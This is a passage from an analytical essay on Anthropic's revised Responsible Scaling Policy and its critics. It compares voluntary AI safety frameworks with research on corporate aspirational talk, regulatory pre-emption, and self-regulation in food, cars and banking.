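In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 drops this pledge and leaves two narrower promises to delay development and release. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could automate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good. The company admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met.

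The old pledge also had exceptions, and GovAI traces how they grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic used to have a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it, whereas now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

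Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead, and the careful company would lose influence and be able to do less safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also wanted to remove the incentive to misjudge models, since a company can more easily report honestly that a model is dangerous when the report doesn't oblige it to stop.

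This last point became a practical matter within the year. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain probably due to AI. An AI-written article on a Swedish news site, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relays a claim that the company now states in its stock-market filing that it "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI development. The claim is third-hand and may be wrong. If it is right, then less than nine months after Anthropic dropped its requirement for either security that could withstand attacks by states or a pause, it reached roughly the point at which that requirement would have applied.

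### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He thanks the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promises but thinks it should still face consequences. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving a different impression, and GovAI adds that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky's defense is weaker than it seems, because the old policy put the pledge at the start of its executive summary and the exception in a footnote.

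GovAI was at first mainly worried about losing the commitment to pause. A company that stops work gives a costly signal that it takes the danger seriously, which might move governments or rivals to act. A company that reports unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway will cause less alarm. Karnofsky thinks a pause in the grey zone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but he doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

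Anthropic has since slowed down without having promised to. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new advanced models. This weakens the fear that a company without a pledge will never stop. But news coverage did not link the decision to the policy, so it can't be counted as a success for the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, but this is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause of several years.

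Another objection uses Karnofsky's own evidence against him. In a second post, Mowshowitz relays the view of a commenter called aysja that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when the result might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself is in trouble. Dropping the pause removes one source of pressure, but the company still has commercial reasons to judge its models favorably, and it still does most of the judging. GovAI makes a similar point about the new documents, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. GovAI thinks Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

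Mowshowitz calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Karnofsky largely agrees. Nothing in the text forces a company to write a good Roadmap or an honest Risk Report, and he doesn't think any text could improve a company where nobody cares about safety. He expects employees who do care to produce good documents and outsiders to compare them, so that other companies feel pressure to match the best ones. GovAI fears that rivals will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. Karnofsky answers that no leading developer would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, so little is lost when they admit it.

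If the problem is that no company can safely act alone, the obvious solution is a law that binds them all, and GovAI thinks Anthropic was doing less to get one than its own reasoning required. Karnofsky wrote that he was sad about the lack of interest in sufficient regulation but treated it as a fact to plan around, and one reader of his essay accused him of avoiding responsibility. Amodei has since gone further. In his November essay, WPXI reports, he called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which would require every developer to do roughly what Anthropic had stopped promising to do alone.

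GovAI ended up more favorable to the change than it was at first. It compares three options Anthropic had: keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge and then use the exception, or openly drop the pledge and add other measures. The second would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI prefers the third because it considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment that nobody will follow. This argument holds only if Anthropic would not have paused, and GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely.

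### Comparison with the argument about corporate responsibility

Nobody seems to have applied the term "aspirational talk" to AI safety frameworks. Mowshowitz comes closest when he describes Karnofsky's new strategy as "having aspirational goals". Karnofsky, Anthropic and GovAI don't draw on Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, so any parallel between the two arguments is an inference.

The defense of aspirational talk and the case for publishing AI safety frameworks both rely on companies being embarrassed when they miss their goals, so someone has to keep track. Christensen and colleagues want companies to document their efforts, including the failed ones, in return for the public's patience. Anthropic's duty to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports comes close to this documentation, but the bargain is incomplete because critics have no agreed say in revising the goals.

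Karnofsky sees most of the pressure as coming from inside the company. Christensen and colleagues also expect employees to take a firm's public words seriously, but they rely especially on outsiders to demand action. Karnofsky hardly mentions campaigners or journalists in his account of the classifiers. In that account, the policy worked because employees knew that their leaders supported the goal and that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. This is good evidence that public words can change conduct at a company whose staff already care about the subject, but weak evidence about companies whose staff don't.

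The two kinds of statement also differ in precision. Most talk of corporate responsibility is too vague for any single event to contradict it. But an if-then commitment names a trigger and an action, so people can say in advance what would breach it. Christensen and colleagues expect talk to start vague and become precise later. Anthropic instead started with firm if-then commitments, although it had never fully defined the safeguards for its highest levels. It then became vaguer about distant dangers and more exact about its work over the coming months.

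Even a carefully worded trigger can be hard to apply. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0 of its framework, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. By version 3.4, the threshold was crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double speed, two such years would fit into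 one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same.

A trigger that requires a developer to stop when its model becomes dangerous also gives the developer a strong reason to conclude that the model is safe. Vague ideals don't create this danger. A furniture maker that hopes to use only certified timber, for example, gains nothing by pretending that its forests are less endangered than they are. A precise trigger makes a breach easier to see only if someone outside the company can check whether the trigger has occurred.

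The arguments differ most over how ambitious commitments should be. Christensen and colleagues think that an ideal can be useful even if a company never fully lives up to it. Karnofsky found that requirements Anthropic had no realistic way of meeting gave its staff little to work toward and distorted its judgment. Version 3.0 keeps the high ideal as advice to the whole industry and sets nearer goals for the company to work toward. If Karnofsky is right, publishing a standard far above current practice helps only when people at the company can see a way to reach it.

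Karnofsky also gives some support to the claim that harsh accusations drive companies to publish lower ideals. He had expected to revise the first policy as he learned, and he was frustrated that people treated any loosening as dishonorable. He writes that if he had foreseen this, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design from the start. This is one person's account of what he would have done, written in defense of a retreat from earlier commitments. But it concerns a real policy, and it suggests that a company may lower its ambitions because it expects critics to hold it to the first version.

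## The argument that weak commitments buy legitimacy and delay law

Some critics of voluntary frameworks would not see it as a loss if fear of criticism led AI developers to promise less. They think ambitious promises can do more harm than modest ones, because people who believe the ambitious ones stop looking for another solution.

According to this argument, talk lets companies put off acting, and it also leads campaigners and lawmakers to put off the law that would have forced the companies to act.

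### Talk that takes the place of action

Nils Brunsson's idea of compensating talk starts from the fact that organizations face conflicting demands. An oil company's investors want it to sell more oil, and much of the public wants it to sell less. Selling slightly less would annoy both. The company can instead make speeches about clean energy to satisfy the public while selling more oil to satisfy its investors. Brunsson thinks organizations of all kinds do this, often without anyone planning to deceive.

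Brunsson's claim goes further than decoupling, in which policy and conduct drift apart. He holds that talk and decisions in one direction "compensate for actions in the opposite direction", so the talk makes matching action less likely. Christensen and colleagues report his example of an organization that sets up a council for gender equality. The council reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the issue, which lets the organization postpone action or never take it. Even if the council's members are sincere and hard-working, staff who had been complaining about unequal pay now wait for its report.

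Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen object that Brunsson looks mainly at the short term, and they accuse him of turning one pattern into a general law. He rejected the simple view that talk leads to action, but in their opinion he replaced it with an equally simple view that talk prevents action. If that were always true, a company could only harm responsible business by speaking in favor of it. Brunsson does allow that hypocrisy can be unstable, with talk gradually turning into action, but he thinks it is mostly stable.

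Their reply is effective against the claim of a universal law, since a few cases in which talk led to action are enough to refute it. It is weaker against the narrower claim that compensating talk is common, or common in one industry. How long the action takes also matters. If the council brings about equal pay after fifteen years, many of the women who complained will have left.

The dispute so far concerns only what the organization does. But suppose a minister who was about to propose an equal-pay law heard about the council and decided to wait. The organization might then improve slowly, as Christensen and colleagues hope, but its staff could still be worse off than if it had never set up the council.

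### How a voluntary standard can prevent a law

Regulatory pre-emption occurs when a voluntary measure weakens demand for a law by seeming to have dealt with the problem. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of it, adapted from the theory of how established firms keep competitors out of a market, for example by building so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money. In the model, companies try to keep the public from campaigning for a law. Campaigning is costly, since people have to organize, raise money and lobby. If companies restrain themselves first, the public is already better off and has less to gain from a campaign, so it may not start one.

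Take an invented case. Factories pollute a river, and a law against it would be worth 100 to the people who live there. Campaigning for the law would cost them 30, so they would come out 70 ahead. Before they start, the factories announce a voluntary standard, which the residents believe will deliver 75. A law would now add only 25, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. How the residents fare depends on what the factories actually do:

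| Outcome | Benefit to residents | Cost of campaign | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They campaign and get the law | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| The standard delivers the 75 they expect | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| The standard delivers only 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the factories keep their word, the residents do slightly better than they would with a law, because they save the cost of fighting for it. If the standard delivers only 30, the residents miss out on a net gain of 40.

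More generally, suppose the law is worth *B* to the residents, campaigning for it costs them *C*, and they estimate that the standard is worth *V*. They stay at home if *B* − *V* is less than *C*, or equivalently if *V* is greater than *B* − *C*, which is what they would have gained from campaigning. So residents who estimate *V* correctly never lose by staying at home. In this simple version, all the harm comes from people overestimating what the standard does.

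Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms responded to this threat by reducing their releases. This is evidence that companies regulate themselves partly to avoid laws, as critics suspect, and that they sometimes do so by polluting less. American law already required many factories to report their toxic releases, which probably made it harder to get credit for cuts they hadn't made. Outsiders have much less information for judging whether an AI developer's safeguards work.

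The more a campaign would cost, the weaker the voluntary standard can be. If the residents would have to spend 80 to get their law, the factories can prevent the campaign with a standard the residents believe will deliver just over 20. A weak promise is therefore most useful to companies where the public finds it hardest to organize. If the campaign would cost more than 100, nobody would attempt it with or without a standard, so the residents keep whatever the standard gives them.

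Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers something close to this last case. He models programs in which the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Lyon suggests that these programs may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes an environmental tax infeasible, whereas earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to avoid an inefficient regulation. A critic can fairly call such a program feeble, but it doesn't delay a tax if the tax couldn't have passed anyway.

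A law may also turn out worse than its supporters hoped. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, compares a pollution quota set by legislators with an agreement that nobody can enforce in court. He finds that the agreement can be better for society if lobbying strongly influences Congress and neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. In the river example, if lobbyists weakened the law until it was worth only 50, the residents would gain 20 after paying for their campaign, so a standard that delivered 30 would leave them better off.

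Glachant's condition about the future makes sense because a company has little reason to keep an unenforceable promise unless it cares what happens after breaking it. This may be a problem for AI, because a developer that expects the next two years to decide whether it survives as a leading company won't worry much about a law that might arrive in five. That is an inference from Glachant's result, which concerns polluters.

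The economists also do not agree that delaying a law always does more harm than good. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Egorov and Harstad model regulators, companies, and activists who can organize boycotts, and find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Someone who objects that a voluntary standard pre-empts law therefore has to show that people overrate the standard and that a reasonably good law was achievable.

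### Do people stop asking for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programs reduce demand for government rules. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, recruiting the activists with help from the conservation organization Audubon. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

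Both voters and activists became less keen on a law when they heard about a voluntary program. The change among voters is not very surprising, since most of them have thought little about the subject. Activists know more and care more, and might have been expected to see a modest program as a reason to ask for a better one. Their response is a problem for Christensen and colleagues, whose argument depends on campaigners using a company's statements to put pressure on it. At least in these experiments, a voluntary program did more to calm activists than to spur them on.

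The finding about whole industries bears on the Seoul commitments, which many developers made together. If only one company has a policy, anyone can cite its competitors as a reason for a law. That argument is harder to make when all the well-known companies have signed the same document. By the same reasoning, a single developer's policy should do less to weaken demand for a law, even if it is much stricter than the shared text. Both points assume that the environmental result applies to AI, where people may react differently.

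A survey experiment is also a limited guide to politics because it measures what people think shortly after they learn about a program. Outside the experiment, they would hear from opponents who call the program a sham, and some would later read that a company had broken its commitments. An accident could quickly change their minds. A drop in support for regulation isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If a program solved most of the problem, the residents in the river example would be right to want a law less.

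In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), Dana and Nadler describe the work of Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception in a field that had mostly ignored whether voluntary standards weaken public demand for laws. That work covered a reasonable spread of six environmental issues, but one influential set of experiments is not enough to show how large the effect is in general.

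### Salt in England

England's experience with salt shows what can happen when companies get more freedom to set their own standards. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the agency consulted the industry and in 2006 published targets for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in products with a databank and measured people's intake with repeated national surveys of 24-hour urine samples. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57 percent in breakfast cereals and 25 percent in sweet biscuits.

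In 2011 the government replaced this program with the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Companies could now choose which pledges to sign, set their own targets, and report their progress to the Department of Health.

*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of the change using an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before a policy changes and checks whether the trend is different afterwards. The data came from 24-hour urine samples, which are more reliable than asking people what they eat. Before 2011, average salt intake had been falling each year by 0.20 grams a day among men and 0.12 among women. Afterwards the yearly fall slowed to 0.11 grams among men and 0.07 among women. By 2018, men were eating about 0.6 grams a day more than if the earlier trend had continued.

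Using these trends in a computer simulation of the English population, Laverty and colleagues estimated that about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018 were attributable to the Deal. They concluded that such partnerships are "unlikely to produce optimal health gains" if they lack robust and independent targets, monitoring and enforcement.

The slowdown in salt reduction is better established than the estimates of how many people it made ill, which assume that intake would have kept falling at the old rate. The decline might have slowed anyway, since manufacturers presumably made the easiest cuts first. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food, and doubted that salt has much to do with stomach cancer.

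A bigger difficulty for critics of self-regulation is that the earlier program was also voluntary. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* describes it as based on voluntary agreements with the food industry. Anthony Laverty told Medical Xpress (2019) that mandatory approaches are "much more effective" than self-regulation at reducing salt and sugar, but his evidence came from other countries. The English study compares a voluntary program in which a public agency set the targets and checked the results with one in which companies did more of the setting and checking themselves. It suggests that who sets and checks a target matters a great deal, even when the target is not legally binding.

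The study also doesn't show that the Deal prevented a law. That would require evidence that ministers or Parliament would otherwise have imposed limits on salt. The Deal may simply have been a worse voluntary program than the one it replaced.

### Cars in Europe

The European car industry made a much more precise promise. In 1998 its trade association, ACEA, agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers accepted the same target for 2009. Governments collected figures on new cars every year, and the Commission had made clear it would consider a law if the industry fell short.

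Emissions fell, but too slowly. In February 2007, the Commission concluded that the industry would miss its target and announced that it would propose a law. New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008. In April 2009, the European Union adopted a regulation that set an average of 130 grams, phased it in between 2012 and 2015, and fined manufacturers that exceeded their limits. In official tests, the average fell below 130 grams in 2013.

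The voluntary promise visibly failed and a binding limit followed, so this case doesn't fit the simple story in which a promise persuades the public that a law is unnecessary and the law never comes. The 1998 agreement probably made the law easier to write, because the industry had already accepted an average for new cars as the measure. By 2007 manufacturers could hardly argue that nobody knew how to set a target.

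But the law came eleven years after the agreement, and its limits began to apply three years later. Cars stay on the road for a long time, so those sold in the meantime kept emitting more than they would have under an earlier limit. Whether the agreement caused the delay depends on whether the European Union could have passed a law in 1998. Countries with large car industries might well have blocked it. If so, the agreement brought some improvement in years when there would have been no law anyway.

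It is also hard to say how much better the law worked than the promise. Emissions fell faster once a law was coming, but a recession and new national taxes also pushed buyers toward smaller cars. Manufacturers also got better at laboratory tests, so the official figures increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road.

The threat of legislation probably did more than the wording of the agreement to keep the industry making progress. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites work by the OECD and others finding that many voluntary agreements would perform better if there were a real threat that governments would use other measures when companies miss their targets. It also reports analyses in which such agreements worked best as part of a package of policies. The car makers had a numerical target, a deadline, yearly figures and a Commission prepared to legislate. Companies in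 England's salt program faced much less of this pressure after 2011.

### The charge against AI companies

Well before safety frameworks existed, critics accused technology companies of using voluntary standards to avoid laws. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that ethics had become an easy alternative to government regulation. Companies were publishing principles and appointing ethics boards while lawmakers considered what to require of them. People call using ethics this way "ethics-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing" a bad environmental record. Wagner also warned of "ethics-shopping", in which a company picks whichever available set of principles suits it.

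Wagner proposed conditions that would let companies keep talking about ethics but make it harder for them to use ethics as a substitute for law. Among other things, a company should involve outsiders early, submit to independent oversight, explain how it makes decisions and keep to a stable list of standards. It should also say how those standards relate to existing law and what happens when they conflict with it. AI safety frameworks meet these conditions better than a page of principles does, because many of them describe specific tests and procedures. They do worse on stability and oversight, since developers can rewrite them and mostly judge their own compliance.

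In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed with critics that companies use the language of ethics to justify governing themselves. She objected when critics dismissed ethics altogether, as if moral philosophy were the same thing as a corporate ethics board. People also use moral reasoning to work out what is wrong with such boards. One can say something similar about safety frameworks, which didn't exist when Bietti was writing. If a company publishes a sensible threshold for biological weapons mainly to impress lawmakers, the threshold is still sensible, and lawmakers can still copy it.

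Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht criticized the frameworks themselves. In July 2024 they predicted that scaling policies "on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Brittney Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies. Hermle and Leicht argue that this can happen even if everyone is honest. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing companies that supply the money and hardware want a return and won't tolerate safety commitments that get in the way. So even a company whose founders care a lot about safety has to behave much like one that wants only profit, or it will lose the resources it needs to compete.

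Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Gallagher notes that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". This supports the prediction that Hermle and Leicht made publicly and well in advance. But "discarded" overstates what happened, because Anthropic kept its promise to maintain certain protections whatever its rivals do.

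Hermle and Leicht expected investors and suppliers to force a developer's decision, whereas Anthropic cited the danger of falling behind less careful rivals. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these explanations apart, since an investor who dislikes a pause probably does so because competitors will get ahead. A law that bound every developer would ease the pressure in either case, because investors couldn't move their money to a laxer rival, at least not within the same jurisdiction.

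Gallagher reaches the same conclusion from the developers' conduct in 2025 and 2026. She accuses leading companies of evading, ignoring or changing their rules when the rules stood in the way of releasing a model. In her view, Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, not because they were wrong. She also thinks audits won't help much if companies write the standards, because a company could pass every year by promising very little. She would prefer something like American financial accounting, in which an expert body outside the companies writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body.

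Gallagher acknowledges the case for letting companies write the first frameworks, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation couldn't keep up. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. She thinks he is probably right that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't want the companies that must follow the standards to write them either.

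### Weak compliance and delayed law are different charges

Evidence that companies don't keep their safety frameworks isn't evidence that the frameworks delay legislation, or vice versa, though people who call the frameworks a sham often argue as if it were. A company could follow its framework fully and still delay a law, as the factories do in the river example when their standard actually delivers 75. A company could also break its promises without delaying anything, because no legislature was going to act.

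The two charges can even weaken each other, because a voluntary standard only discourages campaigners while they believe in it. Once the residents learn that the factories' standard delivers 30 rather than 75, they can see that a law would add 70, and a campaign that costs 30 is worth the trouble again. Something similar happened with European cars, where the industry's failure was the Commission's main reason for proposing a law. So an AI developer that openly breaks its commitments may do more to bring about regulation than one that keeps them fairly well. Critics should worry most about a framework that companies follow poorly and outsiders can't check, since people may go on trusting it for years.

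Gallagher's evidence is mostly about compliance. On legislation, she complains that the California and New York laws leave both the content of the frameworks and the checking largely to the companies. This suggests that the frameworks gave lawmakers a weak model to copy, which is a different problem from delay, and a weak law might satisfy the public even more than a voluntary promise. But she also writes that passing any law required working with the industry's existing approach. If she is right, a stricter law could not have passed at the time, so the frameworks can't have displaced one.

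Researchers can test the charge of weak compliance by comparing what a company published with what it did. Delay is harder to establish because they would need to know what lawmakers would have done without the commitments. The best evidence would be a legislator or official who dropped or weakened a bill and gave the frameworks as the reason. Researchers could also run an experiment like the one by Malhotra and colleagues. They could describe the risks of advanced AI to two groups of legislative staff, tell only one group about the Seoul commitments, and ask both how urgently they want a binding law. They could then tell the informed group which companies had missed the deadline and see whether support for a law recovered.

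## Whether published aspirations changed practice in other industries

For decades, companies outside AI have published ideals they did not yet meet, so researchers have been able to check whether their practice followed. Some researchers studied a single company or standard closely, and others compared many firms. Most of the close studies support the defense of aspirational talk more than the comparisons do.

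### Banks and the Equator Principles

Project finance is lending for a single large project, such as a dam, mine or power plant, that is repaid from the project's own earnings. In the early 2000s, campaigners attacked ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB for financing projects that included logging and palm oil production. In June 2003 the four banks and six others launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing and managing social and environmental risks in project finance. By September 2011, seventy institutions had adopted the standard, which nominally covered about 80 percent of cross-border project lending.

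In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) examined how people talked about the standard after the banks had signed it. They interviewed 34 people, mainly bankers, campaigners and outside experts, and collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. They sorted 3,921 passages by the kind of story each one told and charted when each kind was common.

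In the early years, bankers mostly said that the standard had spread quickly and was good for business. Campaigners replied that a bank could join by issuing a press release and then ignore the rules. From about 2007, the banks talked more about what the campaigners had been demanding, which Haack and colleagues describe as beginning to "sing their critics' song". The banks described new procedures and promised more training, more public reporting and wider use of the principles in other kinds of lending.

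They call the mechanism "moral entrapment". Once a bank has publicly accepted its critics' standard, continuing to fall short becomes awkward, because campaigners can quote the bank's own words and its managers may feel embarrassed. The bank then gradually does more than it intended when it signed, which they call "creeping commitment".

The interviews suggest how this might work inside a bank. Banks that signed needed people to apply the principles, and some of those people cared about the environment and pushed for more. Several interviewees compared the standard to a Trojan horse. One banker who handled compliance described carrying the campaigners' demands into the bank. His colleagues at first called greater transparency impossible, but some years later they decided they could do it and might even benefit. Bankers whose institutions had not signed often said they feared the principles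 "may get out of control". That could have been a polite excuse for avoiding the cost, but it suggests that at least some bankers didn't think signing was harmless.

Other interviews suggest the opposite. Some banks invented lower risk categories to spare projects the toughest requirements, or restructured loans as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles didn't cover. A banker recalled meeting people from one signatory who were surprised to learn that they had to train their project finance staff about the environment. A campaigner said the banks would resist each demand for years, then offer something similar but "very much watered down", such as a working group.

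Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the gap between talk and practice narrowed at any individual bank. They also can't tell whether the campaigners' criticism caused the banks to change their language. They charted a shift from one kind of talk to another. A bank that promises to apply a standard properly may be about to do so, or it may just have learned which promises satisfy its critics.

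Brunsson's theory of compensating talk would also predict much of this. In the years when the banks began promising more, moderate campaigners criticized them less and press coverage became more favorable. The critics may have relaxed because the banks' conduct had improved, or because the second round of promises had calmed them, as Brunsson would expect. Nobody can decide between these explanations without data on the loans and on what happened at the project sites. One campaign group complained that nobody knew whether a particular bank had improved anything by financing 20 projects and turning down 66.

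BankTrack, a network that campaigners set up in 2004 to monitor the banks, still complained when a draft of the third version appeared that signatories were financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling. These loans don't prove that the banks broke their word, because the principles cover how a bank assesses and manages a project's risks, and a bank can do this carefully and still lend to a coal plant. The banks could therefore have met the standard in full while doing little about what most worried the campaigners.

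Haack and colleagues think it probably helped that joining was easy. Many banks signed, so the standard became normal, and banks then found it harder to ignore. A stricter standard might have attracted only a few enthusiasts. This is a reasonable conjecture, but project lending had no stricter standard to compare the results with.

### Shell and twenty years of strategy documents

Defenders of aspirational talk often cite Sharon Livesey and Julie Graham's 2007 study of Shell. In 1995 campaigners attacked Shell over its conduct in Nigeria and its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. The company then began using the language of sustainable development. Livesey and Graham analyzed this language and, according to Christensen and colleagues, argued that the way Shell described its responsibilities influenced what it did about them.

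An analysis of a company's language can show how its managers came to see a problem differently, but showing that the new language, rather than the original scandal, changed the company's conduct is much harder. Shell had just been through a consumer boycott and had good reason to behave more carefully regardless of what it published. The conclusion also depends on the period studied. In 2024 Shell loosened its target for reducing the carbon intensity of its products by 2030 and dropped its target for 2035.

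*Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* (Penttilä, 2020) followed one organization through the strategy processes it held every two years over two decades. The organization's aspirations entered its official strategy through discussions with stakeholders. In later rounds, it spelled them out and extended them to new areas of the business, and it evaluated them in subsequent communications.

This is useful evidence that companies do not always forget an ideal when a new chief executive arrives. But Penttilä mainly shows that the aspiration survived in the organization's texts. A goal may last through ten rounds of planning because managers take it seriously, or because it never requires them to give anything up.

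None of these researchers picked their cases at random. The Equator Principles had spread unusually widely, Shell was famous for changing its language, and Penttilä needed an organization that had kept returning to its aspirations. Such studies can show that talk sometimes leads to better conduct and suggest how, but they can't show how often. A researcher looking for an interesting story of change would find one, and write much the same article about it, whether talk improved conduct at nine companies in ten or only one in ten.

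There are few empirical studies of aspirational talk. In *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*, published five years after Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen's article, Koep (2018) wrote that research on the subject had until then been "exclusively conceptual". Koep's thesis analyzes how industry experts discuss such talk and how one multinational handled the tension between talk and action in its reports.

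### What happens when employees notice the gap

Lauriano and colleagues studied an award-winning cosmetics company whose high aspirations raised its employees' moral expectations, so they were more disappointed when its conduct fell short. The case is difficult for defenders of aspirational talk because the company was not a fraud.

Employees didn't all react in the same way. Lauriano and colleagues distinguish people who judge a company by the consequences of its actions from people who judge it by duties and principles. If a company promised to stop using plastic packaging but only halved it, the first group might be pleased with the reduction, while people who think a promise is binding might call the company hypocritical. The same shortfall could therefore make one employee work harder and another give up, and managers would struggle to predict which.

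An experiment suggests that an aspirational mission may help a company at first and hurt it later. In *Not Walking the Talk*, Andrassy, Burke and Stern gave some participants a company mission focused on environmental and social impact and others one focused on shareholder value. Participants given the impact mission put in more effort at the start. The company then had to choose between profit and impact, and these choices could hurt companies with the impact mission. Participants responded well when the company put impact first, whichever mission it had.

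This gives some support to the loss of interest that *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* predicts from theory alone. *Hypocritical organizations* (Babu, De Roeck and Raineri, 2020) proposes a model of disengagement in which employees who see hypocrisy conclude that the company's responsibility program is mostly for show, and then voluntarily contribute less to it.

Perceived hypocrisy is a serious problem for the argument that talk can improve practice, because that argument relies on committed employees to hold a company to its words. A company that moves too slowly may lose these employees, since they are likely to have taken the ideal most seriously. But the study where employees saw hypocrisy and the study of Shell, where talk succeeded, each cover one company, so they can't show how common either outcome is.

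### Why companies that commit are hard to compare with others

Researchers can better estimate how often commitments work by comparing many firms that made one with many that didn't. But this comparison has a selection problem, because firms choose whether to commit, and those that do may already have been different from those that don't.

Companies that publish an emissions target may already have been cutting emissions faster than other companies, so comparing the two groups only after the announcement can overstate the target's effect. Suppose companies with a target cut their emissions by 4 percent a year, and companies without one cut theirs by 1 percent. Suppose also that the first group was already cutting emissions by 3.5 percent a year before the announcement, perhaps because its managers cared about the climate or its old boilers were due for replacement. If both groups would have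 continued at their earlier rates, the target added only half a percentage point. Comparing only the years after the announcement would give an estimate of 3 points, six times the actual effect.

Selection can also make a commitment look worse than it is. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, all its firms often suffer. A leak at one chemical plant makes people distrust all of them. This gives each firm a reason to free ride by letting the others do the expensive work. It can also lead to adverse selection, in which the dirtiest firms are the most eager to join a program because they gain most from its reputation. Members would then pollute more than non-members even if the program was reducing their pollution.

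Researchers therefore try to compare how fast firms improve, and to find firms that were similar before any of them committed. This removes much of the problem, but not all of it. A new chief executive might announce a target and, in the same year, replace boilers she would have replaced anyway. To outsiders, the target would seem to have caused the improvement.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

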